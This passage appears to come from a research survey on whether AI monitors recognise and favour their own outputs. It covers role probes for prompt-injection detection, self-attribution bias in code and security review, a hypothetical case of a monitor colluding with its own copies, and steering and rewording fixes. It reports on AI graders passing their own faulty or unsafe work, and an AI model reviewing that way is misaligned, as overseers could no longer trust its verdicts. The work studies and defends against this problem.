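The two studies also examined different tokens. Ye and colleagues measured only the words of a message, not the label tokens around them. In the gpt-oss models, edits to the role mark worked mainly at the tokens that close the message. A model might therefore represent the words as assistant-like while also representing, at the closing tokens, that they came from a tool. Neither study asked a model who wrote an assistant-like text in someone else's turn, the case that matters most when a developer pastes a model's own code into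 a fresh conversation.

A text's position in the conversation can also affect the probes. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the beginning had a "system" probability close to 100%. When Ye and colleagues put a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens in, its "system" probability was only about 5%. Position is much less of a problem in the experiments on the role mark, because each text stayed in roughly the same place while the turn it belonged to changed.

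### How reliable are role probes?

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) tested whether an adapted role probe could detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside material that a model is supposed to process. They scored how strongly the probe assigned that material to the system role in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it.

The two AUCs they report for each model are easy to misread. Both compare injections with the same 1,000 harmless prompts, but one uses only injections that the model followed and the other uses only those it didn't follow.

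| Model | Followed injections against harmless prompts | Unfollowed injections against harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it | 0.802 | 0.757 |

The gap between the two figures is 0.190 for Qwen but only 0.046 for Gemma. Because both figures use the same harmless prompts, the gap suggests that the probe responds more when the outside text influences the model, though neither figure compares followed injections directly with unfollowed ones.

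The wording of the injections could account for part of the gap. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed injections with successful versions that ended by presenting the hidden instruction as authoritative, and this wording alone might raise the "system" score. They replaced 53 injections for Qwen and 234 for Gemma, yet the gap is larger for Qwen, so the replacements can't be the main reason for Qwen's gap.

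Even an injection that the model followed scored lower than a harmless prompt about one time in five. Across all injections, the role probe had an AUC of 0.707 on Qwen, the lowest of the five methods in the study, and 0.770 on Gemma, the second highest. Gupta and Tembey call their version exploratory, partly because it measures the system role in a user message, while the original work measured the user role in tool output.

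These scores also don't directly measure authorship. The experiment did not measure the "assistant" role, and by the criterion of Li and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has no marker for its own turn.

### Assigned source and actual authorship

None of the 25 models wrote any of the 150 texts, so the role mark tracks the source the conversation assigns to a text. A model could represent the role mark perfectly without representing anything about its own style.

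The assistant label doesn't always determine whether a model claims a message as its own. Wang and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already begun to misbehave seriously, then asked whether the earlier assistant messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of them, although all the messages were in the assistant's turns. It may have detected that it hadn't written them, or it may have disowned them because of the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no comparable transcripts written by the model itself. Either way, a message's content can override its position in the conversation, and the neutral texts had no such content to count against the label.

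No published study seems to have compared the role mark with the direction built from Llama3-8b-Instruct's own texts and human texts, so it is still unknown whether the two overlap. Llama3-8b-Instruct is also not among the 25 models in which the role mark has been measured.

Indirect evidence is mixed. The role probes suggest that the assistant label and assistant style overlap substantially. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), which studied models playing the user, found a much weaker connection. Activation along its user-role vector had a correlation of only 0.26 with how brief and informal the messages were, or 0.29 after accounting for length.

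Comparing the two directions would require measuring both in one model, at the same layer and on the same tokens. Measuring them only where the answer begins would be misleading, because they could look alike just because both contain the decision to claim the text. An experimenter could install the role mark in a user's message and check whether the activations on the message's words also move along the style-based direction. The opposite test would steer a message along the style-based direction and run the secret game to see whether the model acts as though the message had been in its own turn.

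## Detecting self-recognition in a monitor

A monitor's ability to recognise its own work is a problem for oversight only if it changes the monitor's verdicts. Khullar and colleagues tested this on coding and computer-use tasks. Models often judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier work than when it appeared in a user's message. The researchers call this self-attribution bias.

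### The same patch in a different turn

In the main coding test, a model wrote a patch for a SWE-bench problem and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The benchmark's tests then checked whether the patch worked. Khullar and colleagues used problems that a weaker model, LLaMA-70B, had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be plausible.

The model rated patches in three formats. In the baseline, the patch was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it was in the assistant's turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

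Each reviewer's score is its AUROC (also called AUC), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. GPT-5 wrote all the patches used for these figures.

| Reviewer and format | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, new conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
| GPT-5, previous turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| GPT-5, same turn | 0.89 | 11 |
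| Claude Sonnet 4, previous turn | 0.99 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, same turn | 0.99 | 1 |

(One passage in the paper seems to name Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor for all of these figures, but the caption of the matching figure attributes the self-ratings to GPT-5.)

GPT-5 could tell its faulty patches from its working ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, so it had the knowledge to find its mistakes. When it rated patches in its own turn, its ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. If all the ratings had risen equally, the AUROC would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected the problem by requiring a higher score.

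A second coding test measured security. The researchers planted comments in the code that looked like a maintainer's requests for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every patch had a vulnerability and every approval was a mistake. In one setting, self-attribution made the monitor five times as likely to approve such a patch. The test can't show whether self-attribution also raised approvals of safe code.

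Some individual ratings changed much more than the averages. In a simulated office where the model could forward confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues count ten models in their study but name eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. Every model showed the bias in some setting, but none of the settings were long agent sessions with many turns, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

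### What makes a monitor lenient

The bias was strongest when a model judged something it had just generated. When models rated each other's patches in the same formats, the inflation mostly disappeared. Stating the author in the prompt had little effect. A model's average rating typically changed by less than half a point whether the prompt named that model, another model, or no one as the patch's author.

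In the previous-turn format, a model's own patch and another model's patch have the same header and position, so the model can only tell them apart by their text. But the model wasn't as lenient toward its own text in a new conversation. For code, then, the bias seems to occur only when the patch is in the assistant's turn and has wording that the model would have produced itself. This is an inference from ratings, because Khullar and colleagues didn't record activations.

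Placing an action in the assistant's turn sometimes shifted a model's rating of it, even when the model hadn't generated the action. This effect appeared in a set of 200 prepared computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. The results for prepared essays are harder to interpret. According to the text, lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones, but in a table of average shifts, seven of ten models became harsher, by as much as 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. The signs in the table may be reversed.

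Khullar and colleagues varied how many tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use for reasoning before it rated the security of code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

These results suggest that developers who test a monitor on stored examples written by people or other models could overestimate how well it judges its own work. A monitor might score 0.99 on those examples and 0.89 on its own work. If the developer used the stored examples to choose an approval threshold, the monitor would then let through more faulty patches than expected.

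### Leniency is not collusion

A monitor could also be deliberately lenient towards its copies. Researchers who study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, worry that a monitor might infer that an action came from another copy of itself and decide not to report it. This would look like self-attribution bias, since in both cases the monitor passes bad work after recognising its source.

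Khullar and colleagues think the two are unlikely to share a cause, and their data contain no evidence of a plan. A monitor acting to protect its copies would have reason to change its ratings when told "you wrote this", but being told this barely changed them. This isn't conclusive, because a very cautious colluder might distrust the statement. A simpler explanation is that producing an answer makes a model more likely to defend it.

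The bias is therefore not evidence of scheming. It also makes lenient self-review weaker evidence of scheming, because a model with no hidden goals can review its own work leniently.

### Developers' own tests of self-grading

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade transcripts of other Claude models, so it has a practical reason to measure whether the graders favour Claude. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on tests of the model, describes the method. A weaker model generates transcripts of agent work, some of which contain unacceptable actions such as misleading the user or expanding the agent's own permissions. Anthropic tells the grader either that Claude produced the transcript or that another developer's model did, then compares the two scores.

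Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed Claude was the author, especially if the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points out of 10. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points, which Anthropic could not distinguish from zero.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a bias of 0.1 points for Mythos 5.1, the first clear one since Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic calls this "self-recognition bias", but the test tells the grader who the author is, so the grader doesn't need to recognise its own work. In the Mythos Preview version of the test, Anthropic used transcripts from a model that wasn't one of the graders, so that the graders couldn't recognise their own work.

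The test therefore measures the cue that had little effect in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues, and the small differences it found are about what their results would predict. It doesn't show how Mythos 5.1 would grade an action it had just taken. An average can also hide rare but serious failures. If the risk score fell from 10 to 0 for one transcript in a hundred and didn't change for the rest, the average difference would be 0.1.

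A grader can also be too lenient without favouring Claude by name. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique, objects that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. If a Claude grader overlooks a kind of mistake no matter who is named as the author, both scores will be too high and the difference between them will be zero.

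### Deciding what counts as a detection

No one seems to have published a test of an internal self-recognition detector in a working monitor. The basic tools exist, since researchers already monitor activations for signs of misuse, prompt injection and deception, as *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) describes. Defining what the detector should find is harder.

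A detector could look for recognition itself, meaning that the monitor represents a patch as its own. But a developer can usually tell which model wrote a patch from the logs, and which turn contains it from the prompt. A detector that only recovers those two facts is useful mainly for code of unknown origin, such as a contribution from an outsider who used the same model.

What the logs don't reveal is whether recognition changed the verdict. For patch i, an experimenter can measure this as

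Δᵢ = rating in the model's own turn − rating in a new conversation

where a higher rating is more favourable. Ratings vary from run to run, so the experimenter should average several runs in each format and choose a margin larger than the ordinary variation. Suppose that repeated baseline ratings of the same patch differ by up to one point and that the margin is two. A patch that goes from 4.5 to 7.5 then counts as affected, and one that goes from 4.5 to 5 does not.

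Asking the monitor whether it wrote the patch would be a poor check for bias towards its own code. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text as its own in the tests by Bai and colleagues, but it was lenient towards its own code. The two findings come from tests that used different material and placed it in different turns, so they don't prove that GPT-5 would deny writing a patch and still favour it. They do show that a model that habitually answers "no" won't necessarily review code impartially.

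### Collecting matched reviews

The training data should include every combination of true author and turn, so that the experimenter can separate their effects. The numbers in this invented example are average ratings of faulty patches.

| | In the assistant's turn | In a user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the monitor | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| Written by another model | 5.0 | 4.5 |

Moving another model's patch into the assistant's turn raises its rating by 0.5, and moving the monitor's own patch raises it by 2.5. The part that depends on the monitor having written the patch is

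(7.0 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 4.5) = 2.0

A study that used only the monitor's own patches would attribute all 2.5 points to self-recognition. A study that used only the assistant's turn would get the right answer here, but only because the two baseline ratings happen to be equal. The baselines will often differ, because some models make more obvious mistakes than others.

Each cell needs both working and faulty patches, in similar proportions and for the same problems. Otherwise a detector could learn that one model writes worse code, or that one kind of problem is harder. The monitor should also have generated its own patches recently, in the conversation format the developer uses, because stored examples by other authors would contain few affected reviews.

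### Choosing a signal and where to read it

The candidate signals of self-recognition in a monitor are an authorship direction, a comparison of the text with what the model had prepared to write, and the role mark. Lindsey suggests that the comparison may explain how self-recognition works in general, but nobody has measured any of the three signals during a biased review.

If leniency towards code requires both the assistant's turn and the model's own wording, no single one of these signals may be enough. The role mark would be present in every review of a patch in the assistant's turn, including patches by other models, which showed little bias. A signal for the model's own style would also appear in new conversations, where GPT-5 reviewed its code well. A classifier could combine the two:

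score = a·m + b·s + c·m·s

where m is the strength of the role mark, s is the strength of the style signal, and a, b and c are weights learned from the matched reviews. The last term is large only when both signals are strong. If c turned out to be the only important weight, that would support the idea that the bias needs both.

It also matters where the probe reads activations. As with authorship claims, a probe that reads them just before the answer might only detect the answer the model is about to give, in this case a high rating. In the previous-turn format, the probe can avoid this by reading activations on the patch and on the tokens that close the message, because these come before the request for a rating.

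The gpt-oss models are a natural place to start, because Khullar and colleagues included both in their study, and Li and colleagues have already found and edited the role mark in both. A single experiment could therefore measure the mark, the leniency and the relation between them.

### Fixing the layer and the threshold

Ardoin and colleagues provide the nearest precedent for the fitting step. They trained a linear classifier to separate summaries written by a model from human ones, using each text's activations averaged over its tokens. They trained it on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest. They set the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly attributed to the model. Their classifier wasn't part of a monitor, and it didn't have to separate one assistant's writing from another's.

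A detector for biased reviews would need three separate datasets: one to train the classifier, one to choose the layer and threshold, and one to test the result. Choosing the best layer on the test set would make the detector look better than it is. Suppose none of a model's 64 layers contains useful signal, and each measured AUC varies by chance around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the layers varied independently, the best would typically reach about 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but trying several token positions at every layer would increase it.

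All patches for the same problem should be in the same set, so that the detector can't succeed by remembering the bug.

The developer then chooses the threshold based on an acceptable false-alarm rate. For a rate of 10%, the threshold is the score that one in ten unaffected reviews exceeds. Very low rates require many unaffected reviews. With only 1,000, a threshold for a rate of 0.1% would depend on a single review.

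### Comparing the detector with cheaper methods

A classifier that reads only the transcript might do as well as one that reads activations. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* cites research in which text-only methods matched tools that translate activations into words, although the tests concerned factual recall. If a text-only classifier predicts biased reviews equally well, the developer has no practical reason to read the monitor's activations. A text-only classifier would also work for models whose activations the developer cannot see.

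*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* also proposes, as a control, comparing monitors trained on activations from the original run with monitors trained on other states from the same model. For code review, those other states could come from the model rereading the finished transcript. If they predict the bias equally well, the developer doesn't need to save activations during the original run.

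Perplexity is another baseline that takes little compute, and it can be much stronger than it was in some of the earlier tests. Ardoin and colleagues found that when Llama-3.1-8B could see the news article behind each summary, perplexity alone separated its summaries from human ones with an AUC of 99.19%. Their activation classifier reached 99.99%. A code reviewer has similar context, so this result is a better guide to code review than the chance-level result without the article.

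The most direct alternative is to run the review again in a new conversation and compare the two ratings. This measures Δ itself, up to the variation between runs, but requires a second review. An internal detector is worth building only if it can identify which reviews need repeating.

### Testing whether the signal predicts leniency

A detector could separate the four groups of matched reviews perfectly and still be useless for finding changed verdicts. The monitor's own patches in its own turn have higher inflation on average, so anything that identifies this group will be correlated with inflation across the whole data set. The informative test is whether, within this group, patches with a stronger signal have larger values of Δ.

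The quality of the patch has to be held constant as well, because ratings of faulty patches rise more than ratings of working ones. A signal that the code is faulty would predict inflation without having anything to do with authorship. One way to handle this is to fit

Δᵢ = β₀ + β₁sᵢ + β₂tᵢ + β₃yᵢ + errorᵢ

on this group alone, where sᵢ is the internal signal, tᵢ is the score from the text-only classifier, and yᵢ is 1 if the patch passes its tests and 0 if it fails. A clearly positive β₁ would mean that the signal predicts leniency beyond what the text and the quality of the patch reveal. If β₁ is close to zero, the signal may still track authorship, but an alert based on it wouldn't identify the reviews that went wrong.

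A positive β₁ still wouldn't prove that the signal causes the leniency. Proving this would require changing the signal and seeing whether the rating changes with it.

### Why most alerts could be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if biased verdicts are rare. Suppose a monitor does 10,000 reviews and self-recognition changes the verdict in 100 of them. The detector catches 80% of the affected reviews and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It then misses 20 affected reviews and gives 80 true alerts and 990 false ones, so only about 7.5% of its alerts are correct.

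In general, if p is the share of affected reviews, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

The table applies this to 10,000 reviews with a detection rate of 80%.

| Affected reviews | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
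| 100 | 0.1% | 80 | about 10 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |

The share of reviews affected in practice is unknown. Khullar and colleagues chose difficult problems and filtered for unsafe code, so their rates can't be used as estimates for an ordinary code base. A developer would have to estimate the share by repeating a random sample of reviews in new conversations.

Whether 990 false alerts are acceptable depends on what an alert triggers. If each alert sends a patch to a human engineer, engineers will soon start to ignore the alerts. If each alert triggers an automatic second review, the developer repeats 1,070 reviews instead of all 10,000, including 80 of the 100 affected reviews. A random sample of 1,070 reviews would include about 11 affected ones.

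### The authorship direction as a warning signal

Ackerman and Panickssery propose something close to such a detector for Llama3-8b-Instruct. In their discussion, they suggest that researchers could measure how strongly a text activates the authorship direction without steering, and use this to warn them whether the model has registered itself or a person as the writer. They report no test of this idea.

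Their own measurements suggest that the direction would make a weak detector in its current form. Its average value on the model's own texts had a correlation of at most 0.154 with the probability that the model claimed them. To get a rough idea of what this means for an alert, suppose that the same correlation held between the signal and a yes-or-no event that splits the reviews into equal halves, with bell-shaped scores in each half. The difference between the two averages, in standard deviations, would be

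2 × 0.154 / √(1 − 0.154²) ≈ 0.31

which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector would catch about 17% of the affected reviews. In the example with 100 affected reviews out of 10,000, that means 17 true alerts and 990 false ones. Flagging reviews at random at the same rate would catch 10. And the correlation of 0.154 is with authorship claims, so the relation to lenient ratings could be weaker or stronger.

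The direction tracked the model's answer much more closely just before the model answered, but the prompts in those experiments asked who had written the text. A model reviewing code is asked about correctness or risk, and nobody has tested whether the same signal appears then. The early-layer response to the text itself occurs without a question about authorship, but it also occurs in the base model, so it isn't enough to show that a model recognises its own work.

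A direction built from matched code reviews and labelled by the change in verdict would suit the task better. It would avoid the original direction's apparent bias against technical prose and target the failure the developer wants to catch.

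## Suppressing self-recognition in a monitor

If a monitor is lenient towards its own work, a developer could try to stop it from recognising that work by editing its activations or changing what it reads. This helps only if recognition causes the leniency. If the monitor passes its own faulty patch because it misunderstood the problem, preventing it from recognising the patch won't correct the misunderstanding.

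### Training models to recognise themselves

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for a causal link. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then received pairs of summaries and answered separate questions about which one it had written and which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

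The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on the authorship question, using summaries of 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. The trend also held when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

Fine-tuning might have changed the models' preferences in some other way. As a control, the researchers trained further copies to compare summaries by length, vowel count or readability, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These models fell on the same line, so the link between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't depend on training for recognition. But a third property could still cause both. For example, a model that writes and prefers long summaries may use length both to identify its own summaries and to choose the better one. Panickssery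 and colleagues would count length as a legitimate cue for recognition, not a confounder. The difference matters to developers because hiding who wrote a summary won't stop a model from preferring long text.

On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was false, but labels had no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail or in Llama 2. Preferences also depended heavily on the order of the summaries. When the order changed, Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences, GPT-3.5 58% and GPT-4 25%. Because the scores are averaged over both orders, Llama 2's scores reflect small shifts in probability that are much smaller than its order bias.

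The researchers say these experiments support the causal hypothesis but don't fully validate it. They also didn't control for which summary was better.

### Familiar text and deserved preferences

A rival explanation for self-preference is that evaluators favour predictable text, whoever wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found this tendency by comparing model evaluators with human ones. If predictability were the whole explanation, a monitor could lose all ability to recognise its own text and still favour it just as much.

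Later results suggest that familiarity explains only part of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine open-weight judges and sorted the graded outputs by perplexity. It measured self-preference with a ratio above 1 when judges favour their own outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, but only 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in perplexity.

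In the rubric study, self-recognition was more clearly associated with bias. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and lower for the others. But a judge may instead claim a solution as its own because it believes the solution is correct, as GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models may have done with successful coding attempts.

A model's preference for its own answers can also be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but often because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the evaluator had itself answered badly. Either favouritism or incompetence could explain this, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to see why its solution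 fails.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate the two. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and a reference model's answer was better, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a bad answer from a third model and measured again:

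excess = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer)

Only the excess can be self-preference, because the judge did not write the third model's answer. The table gives some of the results, with the excess in percentage points.

| Judge | Test | Vote for own bad answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MBPP+ (programming) | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MBPP+ (programming) | 25.8% | 10.3 |
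| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (exam questions) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | QuALITY (reading) | 33.5% | −7.6 |
| GPT-4 | XSUM (summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On XSUM, one of the datasets in the 2024 fine-tuning experiment, GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries more often than for its own inferior ones. That result covers only 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior, so it's weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. Still, GPT-4's votes for its own inferior summaries on XSUM aren't evidence of self-preference.

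Several larger models kept a substantial excess, so the average is a poor guide to capable monitors. This criticism also does not explain why GPT-5 was lenient towards patches in its own turn, since it could find their faults in a new conversation.

### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove self-preference by steering. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own one-sentence summaries with GPT-3.5's, starting from 1,000 XSUM articles. Three outside models, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided by majority vote which summary was better. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed the verdict.

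They sorted Llama's verdicts into three groups:

- In an unjustified self-preference, Llama chose its own summary and the outside judges preferred GPT-3.5's.
- In a justified self-preference, Llama and the outside judges both preferred Llama's.
- In a correct choice of the rival, they all preferred GPT-3.5's.

Llama could also wrongly prefer GPT-3.5's summary, but the study doesn't score this outcome.

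The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, is the same kind of subtraction that produced the authorship direction, but it contrasts verdicts:

v = average activation for unbiased verdicts − average activation for biased verdicts

The other method starts with a vector and adjusts it step by step to make the desired verdict Y₊ more likely and the biased verdict Y₋ less likely. It minimises

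−log P(Y₊) − log(1 − P(Y₋))

This loss is about 4.6 when the biased verdict has probability 0.9 and the desired one 0.1, and it falls to about 0.2 if steering swaps the two probabilities. The researchers optimised the vector on the pairs for which Llama was most confident in its biased verdict, so this method needed far fewer examples than CAA.

The optimised vectors worked best at layers 14 to 16, where steering also best controls authorship claims in Llama3-8b-Instruct. The two directions might be related, or models of this size might just determine many kinds of answer at about that depth.

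The table shows the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed. Some prompts hid the summaries' authors, and others included a label identifying Llama's own summary. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of fine-tuning that trains a model to favour one answer of a pair over the other.

| Method | Authors | Unjustified self-preferences | Justified self-preferences | Correct choices of the rival |
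|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | Hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| CAA | Labelled | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimised vector | Hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Optimised vector | Labelled | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| DPO | Hidden | 49 | 11 | 8 |

A good method would score high in the first column of percentages and low in the other two. Both CAA vectors reversed nearly every choice of Llama's own summary, whether or not the choice was justified. Steering adds the same vector in every case, so it can reverse unjustified preferences without reversing justified ones only if the activations differ in some other way, such as in the strength of each preference.

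The published table also has a row for a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference, with 0.00 for unjustified self-preferences, 0.88 for correct choices of the rival and 1.00 for justified self-preferences. The text confirms only the first figure, that the warning reversed no unjustified self-preferences. The other two are probably the shares of correct verdicts that the warning left unchanged, which is how the paper defines stability. If they were reversal rates, the warning would have overturned almost all of Llama's correct verdicts while fixing none of its mistakes. The optimised vector with labelled authors shows a similar pattern, so its last two figures may also be shares left unchanged.

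### What the reversals cost

The overall effect depends on how common each kind of verdict is. Suppose that 1,000 verdicts consist of 150 unjustified self-preferences, 450 justified ones and 400 correct choices of the rival. Without steering, 850 are correct. If a method reverses the shares u, j and r of the three groups, the number of correct verdicts becomes

150u + 450(1 − j) + 400(1 − r)

For CAA with hidden authors, this gives 145.5 + 58.5 + 308 = 512 correct verdicts. Tossing a coin would give 500, and always choosing GPT-3.5's summary would give 550. The outside judges preferred the judge's own summary 450 times, but the steered judge would choose it only about 155 times, so steering has replaced a bias towards its own work with a larger bias against it.

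With the same mix, the optimised vector with hidden authors would give 584 correct verdicts, and DPO would give 842. No method in the table does better than leaving the model unchanged. If the other two groups stay in the same proportion to each other, CAA would help only if unjustified self-preferences made up more than 37% of all verdicts, and DPO only if they made up more than 16%.

Steering only the verdicts that a detector flags would change this calculation. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the unjustified self-preferences and wrongly flags 10% of the correct verdicts. CAA would then fix about 116 mistakes and cause about 48, raising the number of correct verdicts from 850 to 918. But a developer with such a good detector could instead send the flagged cases to another judge.

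The outside judges' votes are also least reliable in the group that matters most, the cases labelled as unjustified self-preference. People who checked 283 of the votes agreed with 80.2% overall but only 43.8% in this group. If that rate applied to the 150 cases in the example, people would see only about 66 of them as mistakes, and reversing nearly all 150 would create more errors than it fixed. In a published example from this group, both summaries report a judge-led inquiry into Edinburgh's trams, and the choice between them seems largely a matter of taste.

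Roytburg and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Breaking the Mirror*, later warned that interventions not tested on proven cases of self-preference may target the wrong cause.

Even a perfect result would not have shown that suppressing self-recognition works, because the vectors may only push the judge towards the other summary. Barzdukas and colleagues built them from biased verdicts, not authorship judgements, and judged success by the verdicts too. When the prompt labelled the authors, Llama didn't need to recognise its own writing.

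A direct test would be to ablate an authorship direction while the model compares summaries, then measure its authorship claims and its verdicts on the same pairs. If the model could no longer tell which summaries were its own but still favored them, recognition would not be the cause of the bias. If the bias also fell, the experimenter would still need to show that ablating other directions of similar importance doesn't have the same effect.

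### Steering evaluators against other biases

Newer work on steering evaluators has better controls, although it doesn't cover self-preference. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied how seven superficial cues change the scores that models give. The cue closest to authorship was a stated source, either "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:", placed before an answer. On a ten-point scale, the GPT-2 label lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.38 on average, while the GPT-4 label hardly changed them. A note that most reviewers had disliked the answer lowered the score by 1.56 points.

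Xu and colleagues built directions for these biases in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and tested steering on three of the cues that lower scores. Adding the matching direction to an ordinary answer's activations reproduced the unfair score, and subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back to near normal.

Two of their controls would suit a test of self-recognition. Random directions of the same length had an effect at least ten times smaller than the correct direction. Directions built for a different bias had an effect 2 to 2.5 times smaller than the correct one, but 2.8 to 4.5 times larger than random ones. This suggests the directions are partly specific to each bias and partly shared. If a direction for wordiness reduced a monitor's self-preference as much as an authorship direction did, there would be little reason to attribute the reduction to suppressing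 self-recognition.

They also required steering to keep at least 93% of outputs valid and to preserve the ranking of answers at least as well as a comparable change to the text did. They present steering as a way to test causes rather than to remove bias.

### Changing what the monitor reads

When a monitor rates a patch leniently because it appears in the model's own turn, the simplest remedy is to move the patch into a new conversation. Removing the role mark from the activations might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tested whether it changes ratings. Editing the activations would be worth the trouble mainly when the monitor needs the rest of the original conversation.

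Even in a new conversation, a monitor could still recognize its own text by its style. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested whether small changes of wording could hide that style. Models answered questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each answer. They then judged pairs in which only one answer was correct. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73% of pairs, but its answer was correct in only 66%. In pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, judges that identified an answer as their own were also more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

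The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table gives results for four of the nine judges. The first two result columns are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer was wrong | Self-recognition | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 → 33.5 | 8.3 → 7.1 | −0.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 67.0 → 65.9 | +2.3 |
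| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3 → 31.4 | 76.2 → 72.9 | +2.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 → 63.9 | 46.2 → 42.8 | +0.1 |

Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, a much better tradeoff than steering achieved. But it fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges with a marked harmful bias.

It seems unlikely that the synonyms worked by making the judge's answer worse, because human raters found no difference in quality across 500 examples, and judges reacted more strongly to changes in their own answers than in other models' answers. However, a judge that favours familiar text would react the same way, because swapping words makes its own text less predictable to the judge. The experiment therefore can't separate self-recognition from familiarity. Mistral-Small-24B gained the most of the four judges in the table, even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers before the swap.

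For code, Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle faulty programs by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B without changing what the programs did. Accuracy improved or stayed the same against all six rival models, but self-recognition didn't always change with it. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its programs with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, its accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, while its self-recognition went from 13.6% to 14.3%. Judging by the percentages, this comparison may have included only 22 programs. Restyling looks promising for code review, but the improvement may not come from hiding the author.

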